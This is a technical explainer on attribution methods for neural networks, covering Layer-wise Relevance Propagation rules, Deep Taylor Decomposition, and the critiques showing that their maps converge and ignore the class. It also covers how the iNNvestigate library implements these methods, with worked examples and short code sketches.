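The factor for neuron j is therefore cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · (aₖ/zₖ) · cₖ. For a ReLU, aₖ equals zₖ if zₖ is positive and 0 if it is negative, so aₖ/zₖ is 1 or 0, the same as the ReLU's derivative at zₖ. The factors c follow the same recursion as the gradient and start from the same value, 1. At the input layer, cᵢ is the derivative of the output with respect to xᵢ, and Rᵢ = xᵢcᵢ is Gradient × Input. This also holds with biases, as long as the denominator zₖ includes them.

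*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for the epsilon rule by instead comparing how each method allocates the terms of a Taylor expansion to the inputs. The equality is exact only as ε approaches zero.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) extends the argument to other activation functions. LRP with the epsilon rule follows the chain rule, except that it replaces each activation function's derivative g′(z) with g(z)/z, the function's output divided by its input. Multiplying the result by the input features gives the attribution.

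For functions with g(0) = 0, this ratio is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 1, the hyperbolic tangent has a slope of 0.42 but a ratio of 0.76. SiLU also passes through zero, so LRP-0 applies to it without the ambiguity that Guided Backprop has there. Replacing the ReLU with SiLU gives the example network an output of about 4.84. LRP-0 gives (2.16, 2.68), which sums to this output, while Gradient × Input gives (2.85, 3.02), which sums to 5.87. The two methods therefore differ outside ReLU networks, and only LRP-0's scores still sum to the output.

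The sigmoid and softplus functions are not zero at z = 0, so the magnitude of the ratio g(z)/z grows without limit as z approaches 0. For the sigmoid, the ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01, although the function's slope is always positive and never above 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested networks with four activation functions on handwritten digits and found that, with sigmoid or softplus, the attribution concentrated on a few pixels and was not meaningful. Checking that g(0) = 0 before applying LRP to a new activation function would catch this problem.

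### Reasons to favor positive contributions

If LRP-0 were the only rule, LRP would add nothing to Gradient × Input for ReLU networks. Anders and colleagues call both methods' explanations poor because gradients in deep networks are often noisy. Samek and colleagues illustrate this noise with a video of an athlete lifting a barbell, in which the gradient of VGG-16's "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score itself.

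Montavon and colleagues show the difference with a small network that computes the larger of two positive inputs as half the sum of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Near the point (1, 1), a tiny change can reverse which input is larger. The Gradient × Input attribution then jumps from about (1, 0) to about (0, 1), although the output hardly changes. The z+ rule gives attributions close to (0.5, 0.5) whichever input is larger.

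The gamma rule smooths in a similar way. In the form Rₖ = aₖcₖ, its recursion is

cⱼ = Σₖ (wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) · aₖ / (Σᵢ aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺)) · cₖ

Samek and colleagues interpret this as a smoothed chain rule with a bias toward positive values, and point out that Deconvnet and Guided Backprop have the same bias. This bias can make the maps for different classes look the same. In the example network, the second class has the score −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, which equals 1. The z+ rule gives it (0.67, 0.33), which is the original class's attribution divided by 5, so the two maps look identical after rescaling. LRP-0 gives (−2, 3) and the gamma rule with γ = 1 gives (0.33, 0.67), so under both of these rules the maps for the two classes still differ after rescaling.

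Favoring positive contributions can also reverse the order of the features. In the example, x₁ overtakes x₂ once γ exceeds about 0.21, and this order does worse in a perturbation test that sets features to zero. On real images, however, several versions of LRP did better than Gradient × Input in the blurring test by Binder, Weber and colleagues. The example network has too few layers for gradient noise to matter, so it shows the harm of favoring positive contributions but not the benefit. In practice, users often assign a different rule to each group of layers.

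The alpha-beta rule with β > 0 brings back negative relevance, but it can enlarge the scores. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on the image classifier CaffeNet, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Binder and colleagues' 2025 analysis may explain the difference. For a starting relevance of 1, their upper bound on the total positive relevance after t layers is 2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ if β is positive, and 1 if β is zero. The first bound grows exponentially with depth, though actual scores may stay well below it.

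Neither bound depends on the size of the weights, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient does. Binder and colleagues argue that this explains why LRP maps change little when random weights replace those in the upper layers. But limiting the size of the scores does not determine how they are distributed over the pixels. The two classes in the example suggest a more direct cause, which is that the z+ rule discards the negative weights, and these may be what distinguishes one set of upper layers from another.

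### The rule as four lines of code

A program does not need to calculate each fraction separately. Samek and colleagues cover LRP-0, epsilon and gamma with one procedure, which uses a function ρ to modify the weights. For the gamma rule, ρ(w) = w + γw⁺, and γ = 0 leaves the weights unchanged. The choice ρ(w) = w⁺ gives the z+ rule for inputs that are never negative. For a layer with inputs a and relevances R at its output, the steps are:

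1. Copy the layer, replace each weight w with ρ(w), run the copy forward on a, and add ε. This gives the denominators z.
2. Divide the relevances by the denominators: sₖ = Rₖ/zₖ.
3. Have the framework compute the gradient of Σₖ zₖsₖ with respect to a, with s held constant. This gives cⱼ = Σₖ ρ(wⱼₖ)sₖ.
4. Multiply by the inputs: Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ.

In the first layer of the example, with γ = 1 and a negligible ε, step 1 gives z = (3, 6, −2). Dividing the hidden relevances (−0.45, 5.45, 0) by z gives s = (−0.15, 0.91, 0). The gradient call returns c = (1.52, 1.97), and multiplying by the input (2, 1) gives (3.03, 1.97), as before.

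The program must hold s constant when it takes the gradient. It computed s from z, and z from a, so an ordinary gradient call would differentiate both factors of zₖsₖ. Because sₖ is Rₖ divided by zₖ, this product always equals Rₖ, and with R fixed, the sum Σₖ zₖsₖ is the total relevance (5 in the example) whatever the value of a. Its gradient would therefore be zero, and so would every input's score. In PyTorch, detaching s from the gradient calculation prevents this.

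The gradient call also removes the need for separate code for each type of layer. The gradient of a linear layer applies the layer's weights in transposed form, and the framework already provides this operation for every linear layer it supports. Alber shows this with two versions of the z+ rule. The first spells out the transposed operation for two-dimensional convolutions, including their stride and padding. It needs a second function for fully connected layers and does not cover one- or three-dimensional convolutions. The second uses automatic differentiation and works for every kind of convolution. The two versions can return different attributions for the same network, because the first adds the bias to the denominator and the second leaves it out.

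The equality with Gradient × Input provides a test for such code. On a ReLU network, LRP-0 with the biases in the denominator and a very small ε should reproduce Gradient × Input almost exactly. Without biases, the scores should also sum to the output. These checks exercise only the unmodified weights, and three further faults can pass them:

- **Zero denominators.** At γ = 3, the contributions to unit 3 in the example become −4 and 4, so the denominator is zero. The unit's relevance is also zero, and without ε the division returns "not a number", which then spreads to both inputs. Binder and colleagues warn that the gamma rule can produce denominators near zero if γ is too small to outweigh the negative contributions.
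- **The sign of ε.** Bach and colleagues give ε the sign of zₖ. The four-step procedure and Ancona and colleagues' code listing both add a positive number. This is harmless for active ReLU units, but it moves a small negative sum closer to zero, for example at an output neuron with a negative score.
- **Negative inputs.** The z+ rule as defined above keeps positive contributions, but the code keeps positive weights. The two agree only if no input is negative, which holds after a ReLU but often not at the first layer. For the input (2, −1), x₂ contributes +1 to unit 1 through its weight of −1, and the code would discard it. A correct version also has to include the products of negative inputs and negative weights.

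The layer-by-layer procedure suits networks whose layers form a simple chain. For networks with branches, such as ResNet-50, Samek and colleagues move the rule into the forward pass. Each linear layer returns z · [f(a)/z], where f(a) is the layer's ordinary output and the program treats the bracketed ratio as a constant. The value is still f(a), so the prediction does not change, but the gradient now passes through the modified weights in z. The program then computes the gradient for the whole network in one call and multiplies it by the input to get the LRP attribution. The framework automatically adds up the scores wherever branches meet.

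## Deep Taylor Decomposition: deriving each mapping from a Taylor expansion

Deep Taylor Decomposition splits a network into the same components as LRP but derives the rules by which each neuron passes relevance to its inputs. Conservation permits many such rules, and LRP's developers had chosen among them mainly by trial. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) instead treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below and expands that function to first order. The expansion gives one term per input, which becomes that input's share of the relevance.

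### Expanding a function around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and slopes at a nearby point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If f(x̃) = 0, then x̃ is a root point. The first term is then zero, and the sum divides the output among the inputs, with some error from the omitted higher-order terms. For a photo of a building, Montavon and colleagues suggest that a good root point is the same photo with the building blurred. Blurring the building reduces the class score to zero but leaves the surroundings unchanged, so they receive no relevance.

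Applying a Taylor expansion to a whole network at once is hard. Searching for the nearest root point is slow and may fail, and a tiny, meaningless change to the image may be enough to bring the score to zero. For ReLU networks without biases, a point on the line from the origin to x, very close to the origin, works as a root point, but Montavon and colleagues show in their later tutorial that this gives Gradient × Input.

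Deep Taylor therefore expands one neuron at a time. The method assumes that neuron k has the relevance Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where aₖ is its activation and cₖ is a positive constant. The relevance is then a ReLU function of the layer below, and its root points lie where the weighted sum zₖ is zero. To find one, start at the actual inputs a and move along a direction v until the sum reaches zero:

ã = a − t · v, with t = zₖ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢₖ

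Inserting this point into the expansion gives the message from neuron k to input j:

Rⱼ←ₖ = cₖwⱼₖ(aⱼ − ãⱼ) = (vⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢₖ) · Rₖ

Neither the constant cₖ nor the bias appears separately any more. The fractions sum to 1 for any direction v, so every rule of this form conserves relevance, and the rules differ only in their choice of v.

### Three input ranges and their rules

Montavon and colleagues require the root point to be an input that the layer could actually receive. They derive a rule for each of three input ranges:

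- **Unrestricted inputs.** The shortest path to a root point runs along the weights, so vⱼ = wⱼₖ. This gives the w-squared rule, with fractions wⱼₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ². The input values affect the result only through Rₖ.
- **Non-negative inputs.** The nearest root point may have negative coordinates, which cannot occur after a ReLU. The method therefore lowers only the inputs with positive weights, moving them toward zero, so vⱼ = aⱼ for those inputs and 0 for the rest. At the end of this path, the sum contains only negative or zero terms, provided that the bias is not positive, so the path must contain a root point. The result is the z+ rule, aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺.
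- **Bounded inputs.** Pixel j lies between a lowest value lⱼ ≤ 0 and a highest value hⱼ ≥ 0. The method moves pixels with positive weights toward lⱼ and pixels with negative weights toward hⱼ, so vⱼ is xⱼ − lⱼ or xⱼ − hⱼ. The resulting box rule has fractions (xⱼwⱼₖ − lⱼwⱼₖ⁺ − hⱼwⱼₖ⁻) / Σᵢ (xᵢwᵢₖ − lᵢwᵢₖ⁺ − hᵢwᵢₖ⁻).

The box rule gives a pixel relevance for its distance from the value that would have reduced the neuron's activation most. A pixel with value 0 can therefore receive relevance, which is impossible under the z+ rule.

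In the example network, the output layer receives the hidden activations (1, 3, 0), which are never negative, so the z+ rule applies. Lowering h₂ until the output is zero gives the root point (1, 0.5, 0). Unit 2 receives a relevance of 2 · (3 − 0.5) = 5, and the other units receive none. Dividing this relevance by unit 2's activation of 3 gives the constant c₂ = 5/3. Unit 2 computes x₁ + x₂, so its root points lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0. Each first-layer rule uses a different point on that line.

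| First-layer rule | Input range | Root point for unit 2 | Difference from (2, 1) | Attribution (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z+ | Non-negative | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (3.33, 1.67) |
| w-squared | Unrestricted | (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Box | −3 to 3 | (0.33, −0.33) | (1.67, 1.33) | (2.78, 2.22) |

Multiplying each difference by 5/3 gives the attribution. All three sum to 5.

Every layer after a ReLU can use the z+ rule, but the first layer usually needs a different one because image data often contains negative numbers after preprocessing. Software must therefore identify the first layer and be given the bounds of the data, which the network does not contain. A mistake in the bounds changes the attribution without raising an error. With bounds of −100 and 100, the example gives (2.51, 2.49), and with bounds of 0 and 3 it gives the same result as z+.

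The input range rules out some root points but can leave more than one. Hidden unit 1 computes x₁ − x₂, and at the input (2, 1) its root point would be (1.5, 1.5) under the w-squared rule, (1, 1) under the z+ rule and (0, 0) under LRP-0. All three are valid non-negative inputs. If unit 1 had relevance to pass on, x₂ would receive half of it under w-squared, none under z+ and a negative share under LRP-0. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) conclude in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that there is no principled way to pick the roots and rules.

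### From one layer to many

The derivation is exact for a network that sums the outputs of a single ReLU layer. Each hidden unit's relevance then equals its activation, so cₖ is 1. Montavon and colleagues prove that, if no bias is positive, the three rules conserve relevance in this network and never produce negative scores.

In a deeper network, cₖ depends on the layers above. One way to handle this is to train a small additional model that predicts each neuron's relevance from the layer below, and then to decompose that model. The other version needs no training and treats cₖ as constant. The tutorial by Montavon and colleagues justifies this with the formula for the factor one layer down:

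cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · (aₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) · cₖ

cⱼ depends on the activation aⱼ only through sums over many neurons, so changing aⱼ should have little effect on cⱼ. By the same argument, the z+ rule can be repeated down to the first layer.

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on images of two handwritten digits side by side. A network with 400 hidden units learned to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 otherwise. Expanding the whole network around its nearest root point lost a large part of the relevance, while the w-squared and box rules conserved all of it. Both rules gave blurred maps, which aligned well with the digits under the box rule but imperfectly under the w-squared rule. In a network with two ReLU layers, the trained and training-free versions gave maps of similar quality. Conservation does not confirm that cₖ is constant, because the fractions sum to 1 either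 way.

They also applied the training-free version to the ImageNet classifiers CaffeNet and GoogleNet, using the box rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in all others. The maps covered the whole object, while maps of the squared gradient concentrated on a few pixels. Deep Taylor's results were more consistent across networks than those of the older LRP rules, and it had no parameters to tune. The LRP maps were sharper and tended to assign less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image.

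The derivation excludes positive biases, which many trained networks have. With a bias of 1, unit 2 of the example would be at least 1 for every non-negative input, so it would have no root point among those inputs. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an additional input that can receive relevance. Unit 2 would then have a relevance of 7, of which x₁ receives 3.5, x₂ 1.75 and the bias 1.75.

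### Three methods with the same formula

The z+ rule appears in LRP, Deep Taylor and Excitation Backprop, but for different reasons. In LRP, it is the setting of the alpha-beta rule that ignores negative contributions. In Deep Taylor, it follows from searching for a root point among non-negative inputs. Excitation Backprop, by Zhang and colleagues, is a model of attention. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) describes it as a probabilistic winner-take-all process that runs from the output back toward the input. The fractions of the z+ rule can serve as probabilities in this process because they are non-negative and sum to 1.

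The same function, LRP's four-step procedure, can therefore implement all three methods, though their results can still differ if they treat biases differently. The code in the tutorial by Montavon and colleagues sets the bias to zero, so with a bias of 1 at unit 2 it would give (4.67, 2.33) instead of (3.5, 1.75). Excitation Backprop also starts from 1 instead of the class score, which rescales the map without changing its pattern.

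### Negative class scores

Deep Taylor is defined only for outputs that are zero or positive. An output of zero means the object is absent, and every pixel then receives an attribution of zero. But classifiers often give negative scores to unlikely classes. The formula still returns an attribution for these scores, although the theory does not define one.

The second class of the example network, whose score is −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, shows the problem. At the input (2, 0.5), its score is −3 + 2.5 = −0.5. Unit 2 makes the only positive contribution, so the z+ rule assigns it the whole −0.5 and passes −0.4 to x₁ and −0.1 to x₂. But x₂ supports the class, because setting it to zero lowers the score to −2. Its share is negative only because the total score is negative.

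Sixt and colleagues encountered this in their weight-randomization test, where randomizing the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map. They compared each original map with both the new map and its inverted copy. An implementer can avoid the problem by running Deep Taylor only when the score is not negative.

### Is the factor really constant?

Sixt and Landgraf analyze the theory using the linear regions of a ReLU network, which are connected sets of inputs over which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact within a region, but outside it the gradient may be quite different and the error has no general bound. A valid root point must therefore lie in the same linear region as the input. They prove that expanding layer by layer does not enlarge these regions, so Deep Taylor is subject to the same restriction that makes it hard to find a root point for the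 whole network.

The training-free version has no step that keeps its root points inside the region. Sixt and Landgraf measured how often they leave it, using 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and no positive biases. For the gamma rule with γ = 1, which LRP's developers added later, only 38.70 percent of the root points had the same gradient as the input. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a region, so the share of root points inside the region may be lower. At 13.85 percent of the root points, the network's output was the same as at the input, so these points cannot account for any of the output. LRP-0, w-squared and z+ also produced root points outside the region.

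This small, untrained network is enough to disprove a general guarantee, but not to estimate the error in a trained classifier. Wide layers might keep cₖ closer to constant, as the tutorial argues, while additional layers divide the input space into more and smaller regions.

In the example network, unit 3 is inactive near the input (2, 1), so the z+ rule gives unit 2 the entire output, −h₁ + 2h₂. Its factor is therefore c₂ = 2 − h₁/h₂, which is 5/3 at (2, 1) but 2 at (1, 1). In terms of the inputs, the exact relevance of unit 2 is x₁ + 3x₂. Deep Taylor assumes c₂ is constant, so it replaces this function with (5/3)(x₁ + x₂), which has the same value at (2, 1) but different slopes. Expanding the exact function around the origin gives attributions of (2, 3), the same as Gradient × Input, while Deep Taylor gives (3.33, 1.67). The assumption accounts for the whole difference, including the reversed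 order of the features.

### How the choice of root points determines the explanation

Sixt and Landgraf also prove that, without this approximation, Deep Taylor's attribution is the network's gradient multiplied by x − x̃, provided each layer's root point stays fixed when the layer's input changes slightly. With a root point at zero, this is Gradient × Input. Deep Taylor with fixed root points therefore depends on the network's gradient, although it was supposed to be more stable than the gradient.

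If the root point depends on the input, its derivative enters the calculation. At the output layer of the example, a root point fixed at zero gives unit 2 the relevance 2h₂, whose gradient with respect to the inputs is (2, 2). The z+ root point, (h₁, h₁/2, 0), depends on h₁ and gives unit 2 the relevance 2h₂ − h₁, whose gradient is (1, 3). The next expansion starts from this changed gradient. Since the theory hardly restricts how root points may depend on the input, Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

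Conservation and the requirement that scores be positive narrow the choice of method, but not to a single one. Montavon and colleagues point out that giving every pixel an equal share, or giving everything to the first pixel, would satisfy both. Shapley values, which divide a payoff among the players of a game, are the only solution that satisfies a certain set of four axioms. Sixt and Landgraf note that no comparable uniqueness result exists for Deep Taylor.

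They also considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, which would remove the boundaries between linear regions. But each additional layer adds a higher-order derivative, up to order n for n layers, and it is unclear how these terms behave. The derivation therefore does not extend easily to networks without ReLUs, even though the z+ formula can still be computed for them.

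### Maps that ignore the class

The theory has gaps, and the rules also largely failed to distinguish between classes when Gu and colleagues tested them on the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used the box rule in the first layer and z+ in the others. For each image, they computed one map for each of the three most likely classes and a fourth for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. For a photo of a zebra and an elephant, the map for either class showed both animals.

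Gu and colleagues object that Deep Taylor equates a neuron's relevance with its activation, which is true only at the last layer. The objection applies to the one-layer derivation, but the training-free version only needs relevance to be proportional to activation. Gu and colleagues attribute the identical maps to the ReLU masks and max-pooling switches, which determine which neurons can receive relevance and are the same for every class. The first-order approximation is not the cause, since they prove that higher-order terms would not change the rules.

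In the example network, the z+ maps for the two classes coincide because unit 2 is the only active unit with a positive weight for either class. The masks cannot fully explain the match, since the same hidden units are active for both classes and LRP-0 still gives the classes different maps.

Sixt and colleagues found a more general cause in deep networks. Each z+ mapping is a matrix without negative entries, and sending relevance through several layers multiplies these matrices. They prove that such a product approaches a rank-one matrix, in which all columns are multiples of the same vector. The result then has the same pattern whatever relevance enters at the top, and only its scale differs. Software usually removes this difference too by rescaling the map for display.

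For example, suppose a matrix has the columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). Suppose also that one class gives all its relevance to the first of two neurons, and another gives all of it to the second.

| Layers passed | Scores for class 1 | Scores for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.80, 0.20) | (0.30, 0.70) |
| 2 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.45, 0.55) |
| 3 | (0.65, 0.35) | (0.53, 0.48) |
| 10 | (0.60, 0.40) | (0.60, 0.40) |

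The total stays at 1, so a conservation check would not detect the loss. Each layer averages the columns of the layers below it, and averages of positive vectors always lie closer together than the vectors themselves. Negative entries can prevent this. The theorem also excludes sequences of matrices whose limit has a column of zeros or two orthogonal columns, meaning columns with no nonzero entry in the same row. Convolutions with small filters mix only neighboring positions, so the patterns converge more slowly across the image than in fully connected layers.

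To measure the effect in trained networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at the last layer with random vectors and compared the results at earlier layers. They used five vectors for each of 200 images and measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates differences from a reference input, did not converge. The other methods reached at least 0.99, although the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Under the z+ rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1 even in a network with only six layers.

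Experiments with DeepLIFT support this explanation. DeepLIFT's original rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues separated the two, it also converged. But allowing some negative relevance does not always prevent convergence. The alpha-beta rule still converged with the common setting α = 2, β = 1, and its maps were noisier with α = 5, β = 4.

### Attempts to restore the class

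Gu and colleagues propose subtracting a second map, which represents everything except the class, from the original map and setting negative results to zero. One way to make the second map is to reverse the signs of the output weights while keeping the same score. For the zebra and the elephant, the new maps marked only the correct animal.

They then replaced a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest point and measured the average drop in class activation over the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. On AlexNet, the drop rose from 0.162 with the original rules to 0.203 with reversed weights. On VGG-16, it rose only from 0.371 to 0.391, and Guided Backprop reached 0.448. Since Guided Backprop's maps hardly depend on the class, a large drop in this test is weak evidence that a map is class-specific.

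Subtraction does not help in the example network. With reversed output weights, unit 1 receives all the relevance and passes it to x₁, so the second map is (5, 0). Subtracting it from (3.33, 1.67) leaves (0, 1.67). The same steps give (0, 0.33) for the other class, so the two maps again look identical after rescaling. Sixt and colleagues also argue that subtraction does not remove the convergence itself.

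LRP's developers have preferred other remedies. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues advise using few fully connected layers, because LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons there. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and z+ in the convolutional layers, and reported that the maps then changed with the class. Sixt and Landgraf accept this result but consider it limited, because the upper layers can make whole regions of the map brighter or darker, for example in a grid of 8 by 8 cells, but the z+ rule still fixes the details within each region. When Sixt and colleagues tested the combination, it helped on VGG-16 but did not prevent the convergence on ResNet-50, which averages each feature over all positions before its last layer, so every position receives the same relevance vector.

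Arras and colleagues, whose group includes several of LRP's developers, gave the most direct reply to the rank-one result. They tested the z+ rule on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the objects in them, and found that the maps marked the objects each question was about. They suggested that the convergence might dominate only in networks with very many layers.

Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47 percent of the questions correctly, close to the original study's 93.3 percent. They compared 1,000 maps for the correct answer with maps for a wrong answer and for a different question. The highlighted regions moved when the question changed, but changing the answer made no visible difference. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects activations that the z+ rule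 uses. The answer depends on the final layers, whose influence disappears during the backward pass. A map can therefore mark the right object and still look the same if the network is altered to answer "sphere" instead of "cube". Explaining a second answer for the same input reveals this insensitivity and requires only one more backward pass.

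## iNNvestigate: one program that runs all three methods

iNNvestigate is an open-source Python library that applies Guided Backprop, LRP, Deep Taylor and several other methods to a trained network. Alber, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *iNNvestigate Neural Networks!*, introduced it because the lack of reference implementations made the methods laborious to compare. A user gives the library a network from Keras, a Python framework for neural networks, and names a method. The library returns an object called an analyzer, which computes an attribution for each input.

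The library implements Alber's scheme. A developer who adds a method writes only its backward mappings and the conditions that assign them to components. The propagation backend extracts the graph of layers, tests the conditions on each layer, and applies the chosen mappings from output to input. If a layer meets no condition, the backend uses its ordinary derivative.

### The interface of a backward mapping

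A backward mapping is a function that takes a layer's inputs, its outputs, the backward values at those outputs, and extra state, such as the layer object with its weights. It returns one backward value for each input. The same signature works for any connected group of layers, so a component can be larger than one layer.

Alber's sample code checks for matching array shapes before and after the mapping, but the second check repeats the first instead of checking the returned values. It should compare their shapes with those of the layer's inputs. Otherwise, an array of the wrong shape may not cause an error until several layers later, or may cause none if the framework stretches it to fit.

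According to its documentation, iNNvestigate also accepts a class or a function that creates the mapping for a given layer. Either can do preparatory work, such as copying the layer with only its positive weights, once per layer instead of once per call.

The backward pass also needs a starting value, which a function called the head mapping supplies. The gradient starts from 1 and LRP from the output score. The library's traversal function, `reverse_model`, starts from the output score by default, according to a copy of the code that timexaigroup published with SignXAI, a toolbox based on a modified iNNvestigate. Alber's listing for Guided Backprop sets no head mapping, so with this default it would return (10, 10) for the example network instead of (2, 2), a difference only in scale.

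A negative score causes a more serious error, because it reverses every sign before the ReLU mapping clips the negative values. The second class of the example network, −2h₁ + h₂ + h₃, has a score of −0.5 at the input (2, 0.5). Guided Backprop gives (1, 1) when it starts from 1, but (1, −1) when it starts from −0.5.

### Binding mappings to layer types or matching them to a graph

Alber compares two ways of connecting mappings to layers. In the binding design, the developer attaches a mapping to a layer type before or during the construction of the network, by extending the layer's class or replacing its gradient operation. In the matching design, the program takes a finished network, extracts its graph and tests a condition on every node. Matching is harder to implement, but Alber lists five advantages:

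- The code that builds the network stays separate from the code that explains it.
- The program can modify the graph before the attribution, for example by merging a batch normalization layer with a neighboring convolution.
- Several attribution methods can share one forward pass.
- A condition can inspect the whole network, because the network already exists.
- The program can efficiently compute derivatives of the attribution itself.

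Deep Taylor works only if the program can inspect the whole network. Both linear layers in the example network have the same type, so a mapping bound to that type could not give the first layer a different rule from the second. Guided Backprop needs only the layer's activation function, so it works with either design. Changing the gradient operation is also still practical. For example, the PyTorch library Zennit attaches its rules through hooks into automatic differentiation.

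iNNvestigate uses matching. In the version of the matching code published with SignXAI, each condition has a priority. The program tests conditions with higher priority first, and those with equal priority in the order of their registration. The first condition that holds determines the mapping.

The order matters whenever two conditions overlap. Suppose a developer implements Deep Taylor by registering the z+ rule for all layers with weights and then the box rule for the first layer, both with the same priority. The first layer meets both conditions and receives the z+ rule. With input bounds of −3 and 3, the attribution for the example network is then (3.33, 1.67) instead of (2.78, 2.22). Both attributions sum to 5, so a conservation check would not reveal the mistake. Registering the box rule first, or giving it a higher priority, corrects it.

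The default derivative suits Guided Backprop but can be wrong for LRP. If the hidden layer of the example network had no LRP rule, the program would multiply the hidden relevances (−1, 6, 0) by the layer's weights and return (5, 7), which sums to 12 instead of 5. An addition layer, which combines the two branches of a skip connection, has a derivative of 1 for each input, so the default would send the full relevance down both branches and double the total. Max pooling doesn't have this problem because its derivative sends all the relevance to the largest value. An LRP implementation should therefore stop at any layer without a matching rule unless the developer has explicitly approved the derivative for that layer.

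An analyzer in the library can register checks that raise an error or a warning for unsuitable layers. One check rejects softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, and a helper function removes it from the network. By default, the library also rejects Keras's Lambda layers, which can contain arbitrary code. The user can disable these checks. They catch only the layer types that a developer has thought to exclude, whereas a list of approved types would also catch new ones.

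### The traversal from output to input

Once each layer has a mapping, the backend applies them in the following steps:

1. Arrange the layers in topological order, so that each layer comes before all layers that use its output. Alber does this with a depth-first search. The released code instead reads the order from the depths that Keras stores for its nodes.
2. Store the starting value at the network's output.
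3. Go through the layers in reverse order. For each layer, collect the backward values stored at its outputs. If several later layers used the same output, add up their values.
4. Apply the layer's mapping to the sums.
5. Store the results at the layer's inputs, next to any values already there.

After the last layer, the values stored at the network's input still need adding up. Their sum is the attribution.

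The example network has a branch if each hidden unit counts as a separate layer, because all three units then use the same input. For the gradient, the units send back (−1, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 0), which add up to (1, 3).

Alber's printed listing reverses the two cases in step 5. If the input has no entry yet, the code appends to a list that doesn't exist, and the program stops with an error. If an entry exists, the code overwrites it. If a developer fixed only the error, for example with a dictionary that creates missing lists automatically, each new value would still replace the earlier ones. The gradient of the example network would then be (−1, 1) if unit 1 came last. The listing also stores the starting value without putting it in a list, and it returns the values at the network's input without adding them up.

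The released function handles all of these cases correctly. It creates an entry for the first value, extends it for later ones, and adds them up before using them, including at the network's input. In short form, a correct traversal looks like this:

```python
stored = {output: [start]}
for layer, xs, ys in reversed(order):
    arrived = [sum(stored[y]) for y in ys]
    results = mapping[layer](xs, ys, arrived, {"layer": layer})
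    for x, value in zip(xs, results):
        stored.setdefault(x, []).append(value)
attribution = sum(stored[network_input])
```

This version assumes that every layer output leads to the score being explained. The released function skips a layer unless backward values have reached all its outputs. It would therefore skip a layer with one used and one unused output, even though the used output affects the score. Storing a zero for the unused output avoids this.

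The program must add the incoming values before mapping them because some mappings are not linear. Suppose two layers use the output of the same active ReLU and send back −1 and 2. Guided Backprop should add these and pass on 1. If it clipped each value first, it would add 0 and 2 and pass on 2. The released code checks for values that arrive after the program has formed the sum, but this check can never raise its error because it requires two dictionary entries that never exist at the same time. The topological order prevents late values anyway.

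SignXAI replaces this traversal with one that needs no precomputed order. Each layer collects the values from all the layers that follow it, runs its mapping when the last value arrives, and passes the result back. SignXAI's gradient mapping computes a gradient for each value separately and then adds the gradients. This gives the correct gradient, but a Guided Backprop mapping in the same backend would have to add the values first.

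iNNvestigate includes two analyzers that can serve as tests of the traversal. As the documentation of iNNvestigate explains, `BaselineGradient` uses the framework's own gradient, while `Gradient` runs through the library's backward pass, so the two should agree. `BaselineLRPZ` likewise calculates LRP-0 as Gradient × Input for networks with only ReLU and max pooling as nonlinear parts. The test network should contain a branch, because a simple chain never stores a second value at the same place. Other options check that all backward values are finite, or keep the intermediate values for inspection.

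### Three methods as three sets of registrations

With the backend in place, the code for a method becomes very short. Guided Backprop and the z+ rule each need one mapping:

```python
def guided(x, y, score, state):
    return gradient(y, x, start=relu(score))

def z_plus(x, y, relevance, state):
    z = positive_copy(state["layer"])(x)
    return x * gradient(z, x, start=relevance / (z + eps))
```

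The function `positive_copy` copies a layer without its bias, activation function or negative weights. `gradient` multiplies the derivative by the value of `start`, as TensorFlow's gradient function does with the corresponding argument. It doesn't differentiate `start`, so the program doesn't have to detach the ratio, unlike the four-step LRP procedure.

The methods then differ only in what they register:

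```python
# Guided Backprop
register(has_relu, guided)

# Deep Taylor for non-negative inputs
register(has_weights, z_plus)

# LRP with two rules
register(is_dense, epsilon_rule)
register(is_convolution, z_plus)
```

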